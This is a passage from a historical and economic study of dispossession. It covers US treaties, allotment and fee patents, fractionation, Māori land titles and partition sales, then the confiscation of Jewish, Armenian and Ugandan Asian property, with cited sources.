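Breaking a promise sometimes cost the government far more than keeping it would have. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre, and the government then reneged on the payment. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee were desperate for food and went to war. According to AccessGenealogy, a family-history website, the three expeditions against the Sioux in the 1860s cost $10 million, about seven times the price of the land, and the army also had to build ten posts with permanent garrisons of 3,000 men. These figures are rough, and the later campaigns had other causes, but paying in full would clearly have cost less than the war.

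The Seminoles of Florida fought a war against removal from 1835 to 1842. Foner reports that about 1,500 American soldiers and a similar number of Seminoles died. Historians usually put the cost to the United States at $30 million or more, at least 60 times what Congress had provided for removing all the eastern nations.

By the end of the nineteenth century, the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes against indigenous people and recorded over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing, according to Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict*. Indigenous losses in these fights were probably somewhat higher, and thousands more people on both sides died in clashes involving volunteers and state militias.

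Against these costs, the United States got an enormous amount of land cheaply. It had paid some $800 million for indigenous land by the twentieth century. *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States* puts the total that settlers and the government acquired at over two billion acres, so the average price was around 40 cents an acre. After 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre. The 40-cent average is only a rough guide because it combines payments made over more than a century and includes land taken without payment.

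Jefferson's argument about taxpayers was still sound in the 1830s and 1860s, but it no longer restrained the people making the decisions. Planters, settlers and railroad companies gained the land, while soldiers and taxpayers in other states bore most of the burden of the wars.

### How much land was lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, made the first systematic estimate of total Indigenous land loss in the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records, government maps and the nations' own publications to find where each nation had lived, then compared this with the land federal or state governments recognize as tribal today.

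| | Historical | Present day |
|---|---|---|
| Area with at least one nation | 7.0 million km² | 0.43 million km² |
| Reduction in that area | | 93.9% |
| Reduction when each nation's land counts separately | | 98.9% |
| Nations with no recognized land | | 42.1% |

The two reductions differ because nations often shared territory, which the first method counts once and the second counts once for each nation that used it. Among nations that still have land, the average holding is 2.6 percent of the historical area, and the median is 0.4 percent. Many of these holdings are far from the original territory. The United States sent some Modoc people, for example, more than 2,500 kilometers from the California-Oregon border to Oklahoma.

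Farrell and colleagues measured historical land by county, because they had no reliable way to draw older boundaries and many nations moved with the seasons. They counted a nation with any documented presence in a county as having held all of it. They measured present-day land in much smaller census units, so the comparison can exaggerate an individual nation's loss. If a nation used 200 square kilometers of a 1,000-kilometer county and still has 100, it has lost half its land, but this method would show a loss of 90 percent.

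Other errors make the loss look smaller. Records of some nations are missing, and settlers may have pushed others off their land before anyone recorded where they lived. The present-day figure includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where other people own most of the land. None of these problems seems large enough to change the conclusion that the loss was nearly total. But the data do not distinguish land that nations sold willingly from land they sold under threat or lost to troops.

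The British never made a treaty with the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. They settled the island in 1803 and bought no land from them. In the 1820s sheep farmers spread across the hunting grounds, and war followed. By the mid-1830s the government had exiled the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them died. George Arthur, the governor who had fought the war, came to think it had been a mistake not to make a treaty at the start.

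Tasmania was a small island with a few thousand Aboriginal people and no rival empire to arm them, so a treaty might have done little for them. In the United States, treaties slowed some losses and brought some payment. They also left a written record of the government's promises, which the Sioux used to win compensation for the Black Hills in 1980.

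## Losing land through lawful changes in the form of title

After a century of broken treaties, indigenous nations in the United States still held about 138 million acres in 1887. By 1934 they and their members held 48 million. Congress had changed the form in which people owned the land, and the owners then lost it through sales, unpaid taxes and foreclosures, with little involvement by the army. Nearly every step was based on a statute or a signed deed.

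Many supporters of the change thought it would help the owners. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* explains that reformers considered private ownership essential to civilization and expected it to give Indian families a reason to settle and farm. They also hoped that the government, which kept breaking its promises to tribes, would respect a deed held by an individual citizen. Settlers, railroads and mining companies supported the policy because they wanted the land. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado, who opposed it, predicted in 1881 that within thirty or forty years the Indians would have parted with their title and would curse the people who had claimed to protect them.

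### How allotment worked

Allotment is the division of land held by a group into individually owned parcels. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, let the president order allotment on most reservations. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80, according to *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020). Families could choose their own parcels, but officials assigned land to about 80 percent of recipients.

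The government treated the land left after allotment as surplus. If a reservation had a million acres and 2,000 people, allotments averaging 100 acres would use 200,000 acres and leave 800,000 for settlers. The act called for negotiations with the tribe over the surplus, but after *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* in 1903, Congress could set the terms itself. The government held the proceeds in trust, and Congress decided how much to spend on the tribe's "education and civilization". In southwestern Oklahoma, officials distributed surplus land by lottery in 1901. According to *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship* (2022), the people whose names came up first had first choice of the 160-acre lots.

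The United States held legal title to the individual parcels in trust for 25 years. During that time the owners could live on the land and farm it but could not sell or mortgage it, and the state could not tax it. They would then receive a fee patent, a document that gave them full ownership. After that, they could sell the land and the county could tax it.

Congress soon weakened the trust. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited land. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent". A 1907 law let owners he considered incompetent sell with his approval, and a 1908 law let him sell a dead owner's land if he thought the heirs incompetent.

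The Foundation estimates that about 60 million acres were lost as surplus land. It attributes another 27 million to the later laws, although its *Land Tenure Issues* gives 30 million, which fits the overall decline better. So roughly two-thirds of the loss came when the government divided the reservations, and the rest after individuals had received their parcels. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives a somewhat lower total of just over 86 million acres.

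### Patents that owners did not want

*I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen 2025) reports that the Indian Office, the federal agency that managed the trust, approved nearly every application for a fee patent in 1907 and 1908, then found that 60 percent of the recipients had lost their land. Some of them had presumably applied because they wanted to sell. That cannot explain why the Omaha in Nebraska lost 95 percent of their land, because a commission began in 1909 to issue patents on their reservation to people who had not applied, who objected, or who could not read English.

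In April 1917 Cato Sells, the commissioner of Indian affairs, announced that everyone of one-half Indian ancestry or less would receive a fee patent automatically. His office issued more than 17,000 patents from 1917 to 1920, nearly twice as many as in the previous decade. Between 1906 and 1920 it issued over 32,000, covering 4.2 million acres, and about 10,000 of those patents went to people who had not consented.

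A family could own good land and still have no cash for the taxes. At the Kiowa agency in Oklahoma, owners faced 18 percent annual interest on their tax bills. If the interest compounded, a family that paid nothing on a $30 annual tax would owe about $215 by the fifth bill and $706 by the tenth. Many people mortgaged their land to pay the taxes, fell behind on the mortgage too, and then sold the land or lost it at a tax sale. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she had been afraid when she heard about her patent because she knew she would end up mortgaging or selling her land.

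Some officials and land dealers also used fraud to arrange sales. At the Otoe agency, also in Oklahoma, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a local dealer to get two dozen people to apply for patents. They filled out the forms, vouched for the applicants' competence and charged them for the service.

Three Coeur d'Alene owners in Idaho, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused their patents and would not pay the taxes. They said the government had promised them 25 years without taxation and could not withdraw the promise without their consent. The local agent told them that even if all the Indians in the United States met in council for a year, they could not change the law. After they hired a lawyer, the Interior Department's solicitor decided they were right, and the government sued two counties on behalf of Antelope and Smo. A Justice Department lawyer opposed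 an appeal because requiring consent "would subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian". The government appealed anyway, and in 1923 it won *United States v. Benewah County*.

The victory helped few other owners. Charles Burke, who had written the 1906 act and was now commissioner, decided that people who had accepted a patent or mortgaged their land had consented to the patent. But many had taken out mortgages only to pay the illegal taxes. Others had been at boarding school or fighting in the First World War when the office issued their patents, so they could not have refused them. Congress put similar conditions in two laws, passed in 1927 and 1931, that let the government cancel forced patents on land the owners still held. The government canceled about 470, less than 5 percent of the total.

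The Cherokee won in court in 1832 but lost their land because Georgia ignored the ruling. The government accepted the 1923 ruling, but by then other people had bought most of the land. In 1934 Kiowa, Comanche and Apache leaders asked the government to survey the losses and pay for them. The new commissioner, John Collier, replied that the same thing had happened on many other reservations and that paying everyone would cost a great deal.

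### Children and their guardians

In Oklahoma, the Creek Nation's agreement with the United States gave every citizen 160 acres, including children and the Creek Freedmen, who were people Creeks had once enslaved and their descendants. Nobody could tax or buy 40 of those acres for 21 years, or the other 120 for five years. Congress ended these protections early for Freedmen. According to *Black Gold* (Villarreal 2025), Congress removed them from adults' 120 acres in 1904, and from adults' remaining 40 acres and all land owned by Freedmen's children in 1908.

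Children could not sell land, so guardians did it for them. The 1908 law put Oklahoma's county courts in charge of guardianships, and judges often appointed local lawyers and businessmen as guardians. With the judge's approval, some took large fees from the children's income or sold the children's land cheaply to friends. Three investigators, including the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša, published a long list of such cases in 1924. Guardianship was supposed to protect children from fraud, but it gave people who wanted their land a legal way to get it.

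### One parcel with 64 owners

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and kept the remaining trust land in trust indefinitely. This stopped most of the losses but worsened fractionation, in which the number of owners of a property can grow with every generation. When an owner dies without a will, American states usually give each heir a share in the whole property rather than a separate piece of it.

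Suppose each owner of a 160-acre parcel leaves four heirs. The parcel earns $640 a year in rent, and each co-owner has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to any reasonable plan for the land.

| Generation | Co-owners | Yearly rent for each | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | 1 | $640 | 95% |
| Children | 4 | $160 | 81% |
| Grandchildren | 16 | $40 | 44% |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | $10 | 4% |

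The 64 great-grandchildren together own as much land as the first owner did, but a plan that needs everyone's consent will almost certainly fail, because none of them has much reason to spend time on it for $10 a year.

Dippel and colleagues cite a government figure that the average trust parcel has 13 owners. In 1987, one 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. A settlement in the *Cobell* lawsuit has since brought some improvement.

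### Did individual title make the owners richer?

Economists have compared land that owners can freely sell and mortgage with land that is still in trust. In the late 1800s the government divided Palm Springs, California, into mile-wide squares and gave alternate squares to the Agua Caliente tribe. The land was equally good in both sets of squares, but federal rules limited sales, mortgages and leases on the tribe's half. Akee (2009) found in *Checkerboards and Coase* that people built very few houses there until the government lifted those limits. The number and value of homes then converged with those on the other squares.

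Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to make a similar comparison across many reservations. Their data covered about 42,000 plots in trust and 26,000 in fee simple, the legal term for full ownership. In 2012 crops covered 28 percent of the average fee-simple plot and 11 percent of the average trust plot, but the fee-simple land also had better soil. When they compared only plots within the same two-by-two-mile square, where soil and terrain were alike, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 4.5.

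Officials might also have released land to the better farmers first. To account for this, Dippel and colleagues used the date on which each person received land. Children born after the first round of allotments got theirs later, so their land was more likely to still be in trust when the program ended in 1934. With this method, full ownership raised a combined measure of farming and building by about half a standard deviation, compared with a fifth of one in the simple comparison of neighbors. In a newer version, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2024) found that fee-simple plots were 13 percent more likely to be developed than neighboring trust plots and had 35 percent more land in cultivation. A VoxEU column on the research attributes the damage about equally to fractionation and to owners' difficulty in borrowing.

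This research supports the reformers' belief that people invest more in land they can mortgage or sell. But it tracks the land, not the families who first owned it. If a family lost a field at a tax sale in 1921 and the buyer's grandchildren now grow wheat there, the field counts as evidence for full ownership.

It also gives little support to the idea that group ownership was the obstacle. Since 1974, building on land that tribes still own collectively has outpaced building on individual trust parcels by about as much as building on fee-simple land has. ICT, a Native news organization, reports that the Cherokee, Creek and three other nations in Oklahoma had large cattle ranches and many small farms under tribal property rules in the 1880s.

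Studies that follow people are much less favorable to allotment. Akee's later paper, *Land Titles and Dispossession*, found that many people stopped farming for themselves and went to work for wages. It also found large declines in home ownership, according to Miller, Shane and Snipp's *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (2024).

Miller and colleagues used the 1910 census to compare Native women of the same age and tribe who had received their allotments at different ages. Women who had lived with allotment longer had lost more of their children, and the results implied that allotment raised child mortality by a little less than 20 percent. They also compared how quickly age groups shrank between 1900 and 1910 in tribes that went through allotment in that decade and in tribes that did not. Allotment appeared to raise mortality up to age 25 by about a third. This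 second result is less certain because the samples were small and some people may have stopped telling census takers that they were Indian.

Some allottees became rich from oil, though few parcels had any. In 1913 drillers struck oil on the allotment of Sarah Rector, an 11-year-old Creek Freedman, and newspapers reported that she was earning $300 a day. Villarreal compared Freedmen who had oil on their land with otherwise similar Freedmen who did not. Young people with oil stayed in school longer, moved into white-collar jobs and were more likely to own a home by 1940.

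The reformers were right that tribal title was insecure, since Congress could override any treaty. Land that stayed tribal was on average higher, rougher and less fertile than allotted land, so tribes may have kept it partly because fewer settlers wanted it. But full individual title did not protect owners either. Most holders of forced patents received the right to sell together with a tax bill they could pay only by selling or borrowing. The Agua Caliente, by contrast, benefited when they gained more freedom to use land they still owned.

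### Ten owners for a whole community

In New Zealand, Māori communities held land in common under their own customs, and until 1862 only the Crown could buy it. Parliament opened the land to private buyers that year, and under an act of 1865 the Native Land Court converted customary rights into titles that settlers could buy. The court could name at most ten owners for each block. It could instead grant a block of more than 5,000 acres to a whole tribe, but it almost never did. Communities often put forward ten leading members and regarded them as trustees, but in law those ten owned the land outright and could sell it, and their relatives had no title.

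One person could start a case, and everyone else with a claim then had to attend or risk losing their claim. Hearings could last for weeks in a distant town, and families ran up debts for surveys, lawyers and food. In Hawke's Bay the court named ten people as owners of the Heretaunga block, which many kin groups shared. Several of the ten owed money to storekeepers, and by 1870 a group of settlers had pressed the owners one by one into selling.

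An 1873 law required the court to list every owner, but buyers could then buy up individual shares and ask the court to divide their part from the rest. Māori owned most of the North Island in 1860 and about 9 percent of it in 1939. Wartime confiscations and direct sales to the Crown account for some of the loss.

New Zealand's experience weakens Stuart Banner's argument that Britain's ban on private purchases badly hurt indigenous nations in North America. Private buyers there could bargain with ten people in debt instead of a community that could refuse to sell.

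### Partition sales

Black families in the American South owned roughly 15 million acres around 1910. Many owners had no access to a lawyer they trusted and left no will, so their land passed to all their heirs together, as trust allotments did. Unlike the allotments, this land had no trust to prevent its sale. Any co-owner, however small the share, could ask a court to partition the property. If the court could not sensibly divide it, it would order an auction.

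Suppose 64 cousins own land worth $640,000, and a developer buys one cousin's share for $10,000. He asks for a partition, and the court orders an auction. No cousin can raise enough cash, so he wins with a bid of $320,000. Since 1/64 of that comes back to him, he has paid $325,000 in all. The other cousins get $5,000 each, before legal costs, for shares worth $10,000.

Dippel and colleagues observe that heirs with full ownership can easily solve the problem of shared land by selling it, or by having one heir borrow to buy out the others. Borrowing requires a willing bank, and Southern banks often refused Black borrowers. Black families have lost most of the land they owned in 1910. Nobody knows how much of it was lost through partition sales, because some families sold willingly when they moved north and others lost land to debt, fraud or violence.

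Congress had allowed something similar on reservations in 1902, when it let a single "competent" heir demand the sale of a whole allotment.

### Who wrote the rules

The owners in these cases had little say over the laws on sales, taxes and inheritance. Congress could shorten a 25-year promise without asking the people who relied on it, and New Zealand's settler parliament decided how many Māori could own a block of land. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Partition law applied to white families too, and lawmakers may not have meant it to take anyone's land, but it did the most damage to families who could not get a will drawn up, borrow money or change the law.

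Legal procedure also made land easier to take. A county clerk could sell a farm for unpaid taxes without calling in troops, so the cost of force (F in the accounting rule for seizures) was close to zero. Legal and moral resistance (M) was weaker because the official who issued the patent, the lender and the final buyer could each point to a valid document, and none of them had to decide to dispossess the owner.

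Small changes in such rules can protect owners with few drawbacks. In 2010 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, proposed giving relatives the first chance to buy out a co-owner who asks for a sale, at a price based on an independent appraisal. More than twenty states have adopted the proposal, about a century after Black landownership peaked.

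## How governments confiscated the property of disfavored minorities

When Hitler took power in January 1933, about 500,000 Jews lived in Germany, less than 1 percent of the population. They owned homes, shops and savings under the same strong legal protections as their neighbors. By 1945 the government and private buyers had taken nearly all of it. As with allotted Indian land, officials mostly used tax bills and deeds to transfer the property.

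In *Robbing the Jews* (2008), the historian Martin Dean distinguishes "Aryanization" from confiscation by the state. Aryanization was the Nazi term for transferring property from Jews to non-Jews, usually by sale. Confiscation generally came later. The sales turned shops and houses into bank balances, at a heavy loss to the owners, and the government could then easily seize the balances.

### Sales under pressure

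The Nazi Party staged a national boycott of Jewish businesses on April 1, 1933, and local boycotts continued for years. No law yet forced owners to sell, and a 1938 legal opinion in the Mazal Library, a collection of Holocaust documents, shows that this was still true that year even for the most essential firms. Owners sold because tenants, lenders and local officials made it ruinous to keep their property.

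Britta Bopf describes how Jewish landlords in Cologne lost their property in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Confiscation of Jewish Property in Europe, 1933–1945* (2003). From 1934 the city refused them the tax relief it gave other landlords whose rents had fallen, and one landlord had to pay 86 percent of a year's rent in tax. The Silberbach family leased the ground floor of their building to a chain of Jewish butcher shops. The chain went bankrupt in 1935 after a boycott, nobody else would rent the space, and some tenants upstairs had stopped paying. With less than half their old income, the Silberbachs fell behind on their taxes. The tax office seized the house in 1937 and auctioned it for a fraction of its value in November 1938, two days after the family had fled to the Netherlands.

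Savings banks profited too. They denied Jewish borrowers the lower interest rates given to other customers, bought their houses cheaply at the auctions that followed, and then financed the next buyers' purchases.

Owners still had some choices in these years. Few landlords dared to sue over an unfair rent cut, but those who did often won. Owners who sold early sometimes got a fair price.

### A register of Jewish property

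On April 26, 1938, Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, ordered Jews who owned more than 5,000 Reichsmarks' worth of property to report all of it, at home and abroad. The *Decree for the Reporting of Jewish Owned Property* (1938) also covered their non-Jewish spouses but left out ordinary household goods. Owners had to file by June 30 and report any later changes. Anyone who deliberately hid property risked up to ten years of hard labor. Article 7 let Göring take any measures necessary to use the property for the German economy.

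Nazi sources told reporters that the government planned no confiscation, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Goering Decree Aims at Swifter Aryanization*. But Dean found that the German Foreign Office acknowledged internally that the register prepared the way for confiscation. The United States, the agency also reported, cited a 1923 commercial treaty in protesting on behalf of American Jews with property in Germany, but German Jews had no foreign government to speak for them.

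The register listed about 4.5 billion marks of net wealth. It let officials calculate how much they could make each person pay, much as the loan chests had for English kings.

### Forced sales

On November 9 and 10, 1938, Nazis across Germany attacked Jewish homes, shops and synagogues. Police arrested about 30,000 Jews and later released many on condition that they sell their property and emigrate.

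Officials in the Bavarian town of Fürth took Jewish property without waiting for a new law. A public prosecutor's report, Joel (1939), *Aryanization of Jewish Property*, describes how storm troopers brought Jewish owners to the town hall, where party men "negotiated" with them. Two notaries in another room drew up the deeds, usually at 10 percent of the assessed value. The town paid the Jewish congregation 100 marks for a synagogue, two cemeteries, a school and an orphanage assessed at more than 100,000 marks.

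Leiss, the judge in charge of the land registry, at first refused to record these deeds. The president of the regional court conceded that the sellers' free will was doubtful but told him that every human action was subject to some influence. Leiss gave in but noted his objections in the land files. The court later ordered the notes removed. Göring stopped the sales in the region in February 1939 and kept the profits for the state.

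Buyers of stolen property had good reason to want their purchases notarized. Dean argues that the market would have stayed small if the state had not guaranteed their title. In western Europe, demand fell later in the war, when people began to expect that a victorious Allied government would make them return the property.

A decree of November 12, 1938, shut Jews out of retail trade and most crafts, and another on December 3 let officials order them to sell businesses or land. Instructions from February 1939, in Yad Vashem's *Decree by Reich Minister of Economics for the Execution of the Laws* (1939), limited forced sales mainly to wholesale and industrial firms for the time being. Party leaders could advise, but state offices were to decide.

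Jews who sold a house "voluntarily" now needed official approval. In Cologne, more than half received less than the taxable value, which was itself usually 15 to 25 percent below the market price. One seller, Lodewijk Visser, agreed on a price of 46,000 marks in 1941. Officials kept 19,000 of it, reasoning that the house was worth only 27,000 to a Jew because Jews got no tax relief. Sellers could still bargain for little except permission to stay on as tenants until they emigrated. Officials in Bremen defended such agreements, but the Nazi Party's economic adviser in Cologne increasingly forbade them.

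### The levy of one billion marks

On November 12, 1938, Göring also fined German Jews one billion marks. The pretext was that a Jewish teenager had shot a German diplomat in Paris. The finance ministry charged every Jew who had more than 5,000 marks a fifth of their registered assets, in four installments. It added a fifth installment in 1939, which raised the rate to 25 percent, and collected more than 1.1 billion marks in all.

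Local tax offices sent the bills. Helene Gumpert, an 84-year-old widow in Parchim, received hers on December 13, 1938. She owed 2,800 marks and had two days to pay the first part, according to the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Decisive Defense and Hard Reparations*. JTA's *"Fine" on Jews Hits "Aryans"* (1938) reported that the levy took priority over private debts, so non-Jewish creditors faced losses too.

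Taxpayers could still appeal some decisions, but they had little hope of winning. In 1941 Friedrich Milch asked the Reich Fiscal Court for a reduced rate on part of his income tax and lost. In *The case Milch*, the Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's present fiscal court, gives his case as an example of discrimination.

### Paying to leave

Emigrants had to pay a flight tax of 25 percent of their wealth. An earlier government had created it in 1931 to keep rich people from moving their capital abroad. In 1934 the Nazis lowered the threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000, so that it also applied to middle-class families.

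The rest went into a blocked account, and the owner needed official permission to withdraw any of it. Emigrants could send the money abroad only through a subsidiary of the central bank, and the subsidiary kept a growing share. The table shows how much an emigrant with 100,000 marks could transfer after paying the flight tax, leaving aside the levy and other charges. It uses the rates Susanne Meinl gives in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume.

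| Date of transfer | Share the bank kept | Amount that arrived abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 20% | 60,000 |
| June 1935 | 68% | 24,000 |
| October 1936 | 81% | 14,250 |
| June 1938 | 90% | 7,500 |
| September 1939 | 96% | 3,000 |

Currency offices, customs investigators and the Gestapo shared information about anyone who seemed to be preparing to leave. The post office, the railway and moving companies helped these agencies. The flight tax brought in 941 million marks from 1933 to 1945, more than a third of it in fiscal year 1938–39.

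The government wanted Jews to leave but made leaving very expensive. Ritschl (2019) points out in *Financial Destruction* that Jews could avoid these losses by staying, at least until the levy of 1938 took a large share of their wealth wherever they lived. That was one reason many more fled afterward.

Some emigrants got better terms through an agreement for transfers to Palestine, and others smuggled valuables out. Salli Steinfeld, a cattle trader in Hessen, had once lent books to a poor young man who later became the village mayor and a storm trooper officer. The mayor used the Steinfeld family's last money to buy diamonds and camera lenses for them, hid these in the family's shipping container, and sent the customs officer away after a brief inspection.

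### Automatic forfeiture

A 1933 law let the German government strip opponents abroad of their citizenship and take their property. From 1937 the Gestapo increasingly used it against Jewish emigrants. The number of cases, each of which required a separate order, rose from 155 in 1936 to more than 4,000 in 1938 and about 10,000 in each of the next two years.

Under the Eleventh Decree of November 25, 1941, any German Jew living abroad automatically lost both citizenship and property. A secret order in December extended this to people whom the government had deported to occupied eastern Europe, so the state could take a family's house by deporting the family.

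Jews facing deportation had to fill out another list of their belongings. Afterward, banks transferred their balances to the tax authorities, and officials cleared their homes and sold the furniture, often at public auction. In the mid-1930s, the Berlin tax office that handled such cases had two or three people working on them. By October 1942, its successor had more than 400. The decree authorizing the confiscations brought in about 778 million marks.

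By then owners could do almost nothing. The government had banned emigration in October 1941. Irmgard Baer, a widow in Bielefeld, had received permission to ship her luggage on August 31, 1939. The war began the next day and closed her route through Britain. From 1940 she could draw only 150 marks a month from her own account. In 1942 the government deported her and her two young sons, and all three died at Auschwitz.

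### The Lavy family of Hamburg

Kurt Lavy managed a pulp-processing company in Hamburg. He and three relatives had inherited almost half of it, along with the villa where he lived with his wife, Anna-Maria. They fled to Brazil in July 1938. *The Role of the Hamburg-Bergedorf Tax Office* (Nette, 2020) reconstructs what happened to their property.

| Step | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tax, 1938 | Tax office | About 2,000 marks |
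| Charge on household goods, July 1938 | Currency office | 1,068 marks |
| Seizure order, July 1938 | Customs investigators | Lavy lost control of his share of the company |
| Forced sale of the heirs' shares, fall 1938 | Regional governor set the price | Worth 33,000 marks, sold for 16,500 |
| Levy, November 1938 | Tax authorities | 1,600 marks from Lavy's blocked account |
| Forced sale of the villa, from 1939 | State-appointed administrators | Worth at least 31,000 marks, sold for just under 24,000 |
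| Confiscation, December 1940 | Gestapo | Everything Lavy still owned in Germany |

Lavy's quarter of the shares was worth 8,250 marks. The local tax office proposed to value it at 38 percent of that, or 3,135 marks. Even Hamburg's Nazi governor apparently found this too low and chose 50 percent. The higher valuation made no difference to Lavy, because the money went into his blocked account and the state later took it.

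Paul Rode bought both the shares and the villa. He paid about 40,500 marks for property worth at least 64,000, a gain of some 23,500. The state collected taxes and then took what Rode had paid Lavy. In Brazil, Lavy worked as a low-paid fitter in a chemical factory, where he was soon injured in a gas accident.

### How widely Germans shared the gains

In *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (published in English in 2007), the historian Götz Aly argued that the Nazis won the loyalty of ordinary Germans with low taxes and social benefits, and funded these by robbing Jews and occupied countries. In his account, most Germans profited, including those who never attended an auction of confiscated goods, because the proceeds eased the strain on the national budget.

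Ritschl thinks the sums were too small for an economic explanation of the Holocaust. He estimates that Jews' share of Germany's wealth was close to their share of the population. If the government had divided all 4.5 billion marks on the register among some 70 million Germans, each would have received about 65 marks, less than two weeks' pay for an average worker. Ritschl calculates that the state collected perhaps two-thirds of the registered wealth. Owners spent some of the rest or gave it to Jewish welfare, and buyers like Rode got much of what remained.

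Ritschl's figures cover only Germany, whereas Aly also counts the property of Jews elsewhere in Europe and the payments Germany extracted from occupied countries. These payments were far larger, but money taken from the French treasury is poor evidence that Germans persecuted Jews for gain.

The evidence better supports Aly's claim about how many people took part. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume describes auctions in many Westphalian towns and villages, where people bought goods that were hard to find in wartime. In July 1942 the head of Cologne's regional finance office complained that people hoping to buy Jewish houses were overrunning his offices. Large firms also looked for business. In 1939 a director of the insurer Allianz introduced his son to a director of Deutsche Bank. The son was about to start selling insurance in the newly annexed Sudetenland, where many firms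 were changing hands through Aryanization.

So the average gain was small, but a great many people had a stake in the confiscations. A family that had bought a wardrobe for a few marks had a reason not to ask where the owners were, and perhaps to hope they would not return.

### "Abandoned" Armenian property

The Ottoman government began deporting its Armenian subjects in the spring of 1915, during the First World War. Soldiers and armed bands massacred many of them, and many others died of hunger and disease on marches toward the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.

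Regulations issued that June set up commissions for "abandoned property". The commissions were to list each owner's goods, auction livestock and perishable goods, and deposit the proceeds in the owner's name. Muslim refugees from the Balkans and the Caucasus could move into the houses. A law of September 26, 1915, required commissions to liquidate what the deportees had left, pay off each owner's debts, and hold the balance for the owner.

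On paper, Armenians still had a claim to the value of their property, but hardly any of them ever received the money. The promise cost the government almost nothing, because most of the owners were dead or could not come back to claim what they were owed, but it made the seizure look like orderly safekeeping. In the Ottoman senate, Ahmed Rıza objected that the owners had not abandoned their property, since the government had driven them out by force. Refugees received many of the houses, while officials and influential local families often took the best land and businesses.

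### Ninety days to leave Uganda

People of Indian and Pakistani descent made up about 1 percent of Uganda's population but owned much of its trade and industry. Many had kept British passports after independence in 1962. In 1971 the military ruler, Idi Amin, ordered a census of Asians. In August 1972 he gave those without Ugandan citizenship 90 days to leave. Officials also rejected many people's citizenship papers, often on technical grounds.

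More than 50,000 Asians left, about 28,000 of them for Britain. Before leaving, they had to declare their assets, and most families could take only about £50 in cash. The government then distributed more than 5,000 businesses, farms and estates, often without payment. Well-connected soldiers and politicians did especially well. The government later put a custodian board in charge of the property and spoke of compensation, but for years the owners received little or nothing.

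The expulsion was popular because many Africans resented the Asians' commercial position, which British colonial policy had helped to create. Rewarding the army may have mattered even more to Amin, because he had taken power in a coup and could lose it in another.

### What the takings had in common

| | Germany | Ottoman Empire | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Jews, defined mainly by their grandparents | Deported persons | Asians without Ugandan citizenship |
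| Register | Owners' declarations | Officials' inventories after deportation | Owners' declarations before departure |
| Limits on taking wealth out | Taxes and blocked accounts | Forced marches | A small cash allowance |
| New holders | Private buyers, cities and the state | Refugees, officials and local families | Soldiers, politicians and traders |

Because confiscation laws applied to a defined legal category, other owners could see that they were not the target. German officials could take a Jewish family's house under rules that plainly did not apply to the family next door, which limited the alarm among other owners. The categories also let governments avoid naming their real target. The Ottoman law referred to people sent elsewhere, though it mainly affected Armenians.

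A register mattered most in Germany, where the government wanted to tax people before it confiscated what was left. The Ottoman commissions made their lists after the owners had gone and used them mainly to divide the property. Many Ugandan businesses were easy to find without a list because their owners' names were over the door.

All three governments kept owners from leaving with their wealth, but they treated the owners themselves differently. Amin forced Ugandan Asians out, so most of them survived in countries where they could rebuild their lives and keep pressing their claims. Germany first pushed Jews to emigrate and then trapped those who remained.

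Governments also differed in how they passed on the property. German officials usually demanded a price, even a dishonest one, because the state meant to collect the money later. Amin rewarded supporters with the property itself, so his treasury gained little.

### Ideology, revenue and private gain

In 1971 a journalist asked Franz Stangl, who had commanded the Treblinka death camp, why the Nazis had killed the Jews. He answered, "They wanted their money." In a review of *Robbing the Jews*, Wiesen notes that few scholars take this explanation seriously.

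Irmgard Baer's case suggests that revenue was not Nazi Germany's main motive for persecuting Jews. She was so poor after her husband's death that she owed neither the flight tax nor the levy on Jewish property, yet the government still deported and murdered her and her children. A state interested mainly in revenue would also have had reason to keep prosperous Jewish firms in business and tax them every year, as English kings had taxed Jewish moneylenders for a time.

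The need for revenue helps explain the timing and methods of confiscation. Germany was short of foreign currency and spending heavily on arms when Göring ordered the register and the levy. In 1940 the Gestapo told its offices to prioritize the cases of emigrants who still had significant property in Germany. But the regime had decided whom to persecute before it worked out how to profit from the persecution.

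Historians disagree more about the role of private gain. Bopf concludes from her work on houses that pure greed drove Aryanization and that ideology and law served to disguise it. Peter Hayes, who wrote the conclusion to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume, thinks greed eased and intensified the process but did not cause it. They are partly explaining different things. Greed can explain why a buyer got an owner released from a concentration camp in order to dictate the terms of sale, but it cannot explain why the owner was in the camp.

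Greed and ideology do not explain why many of the people who did the paperwork took part. Hayes argues that antisemites had to hold power at the top, but that officials below them often acted out of concern for their own careers. Heinrich Heising, who ran the currency office in Westphalia that set Irmgard Baer's allowance, had worked for the financial administration since 1920 and never joined the Nazi Party. In 1941 he became head of the regional office for confiscated property. Before the first deportation from Münster, he asked for twenty liters of gasoline so that he could inspect the empty homes.

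## Resident aliens in peacetime and in war

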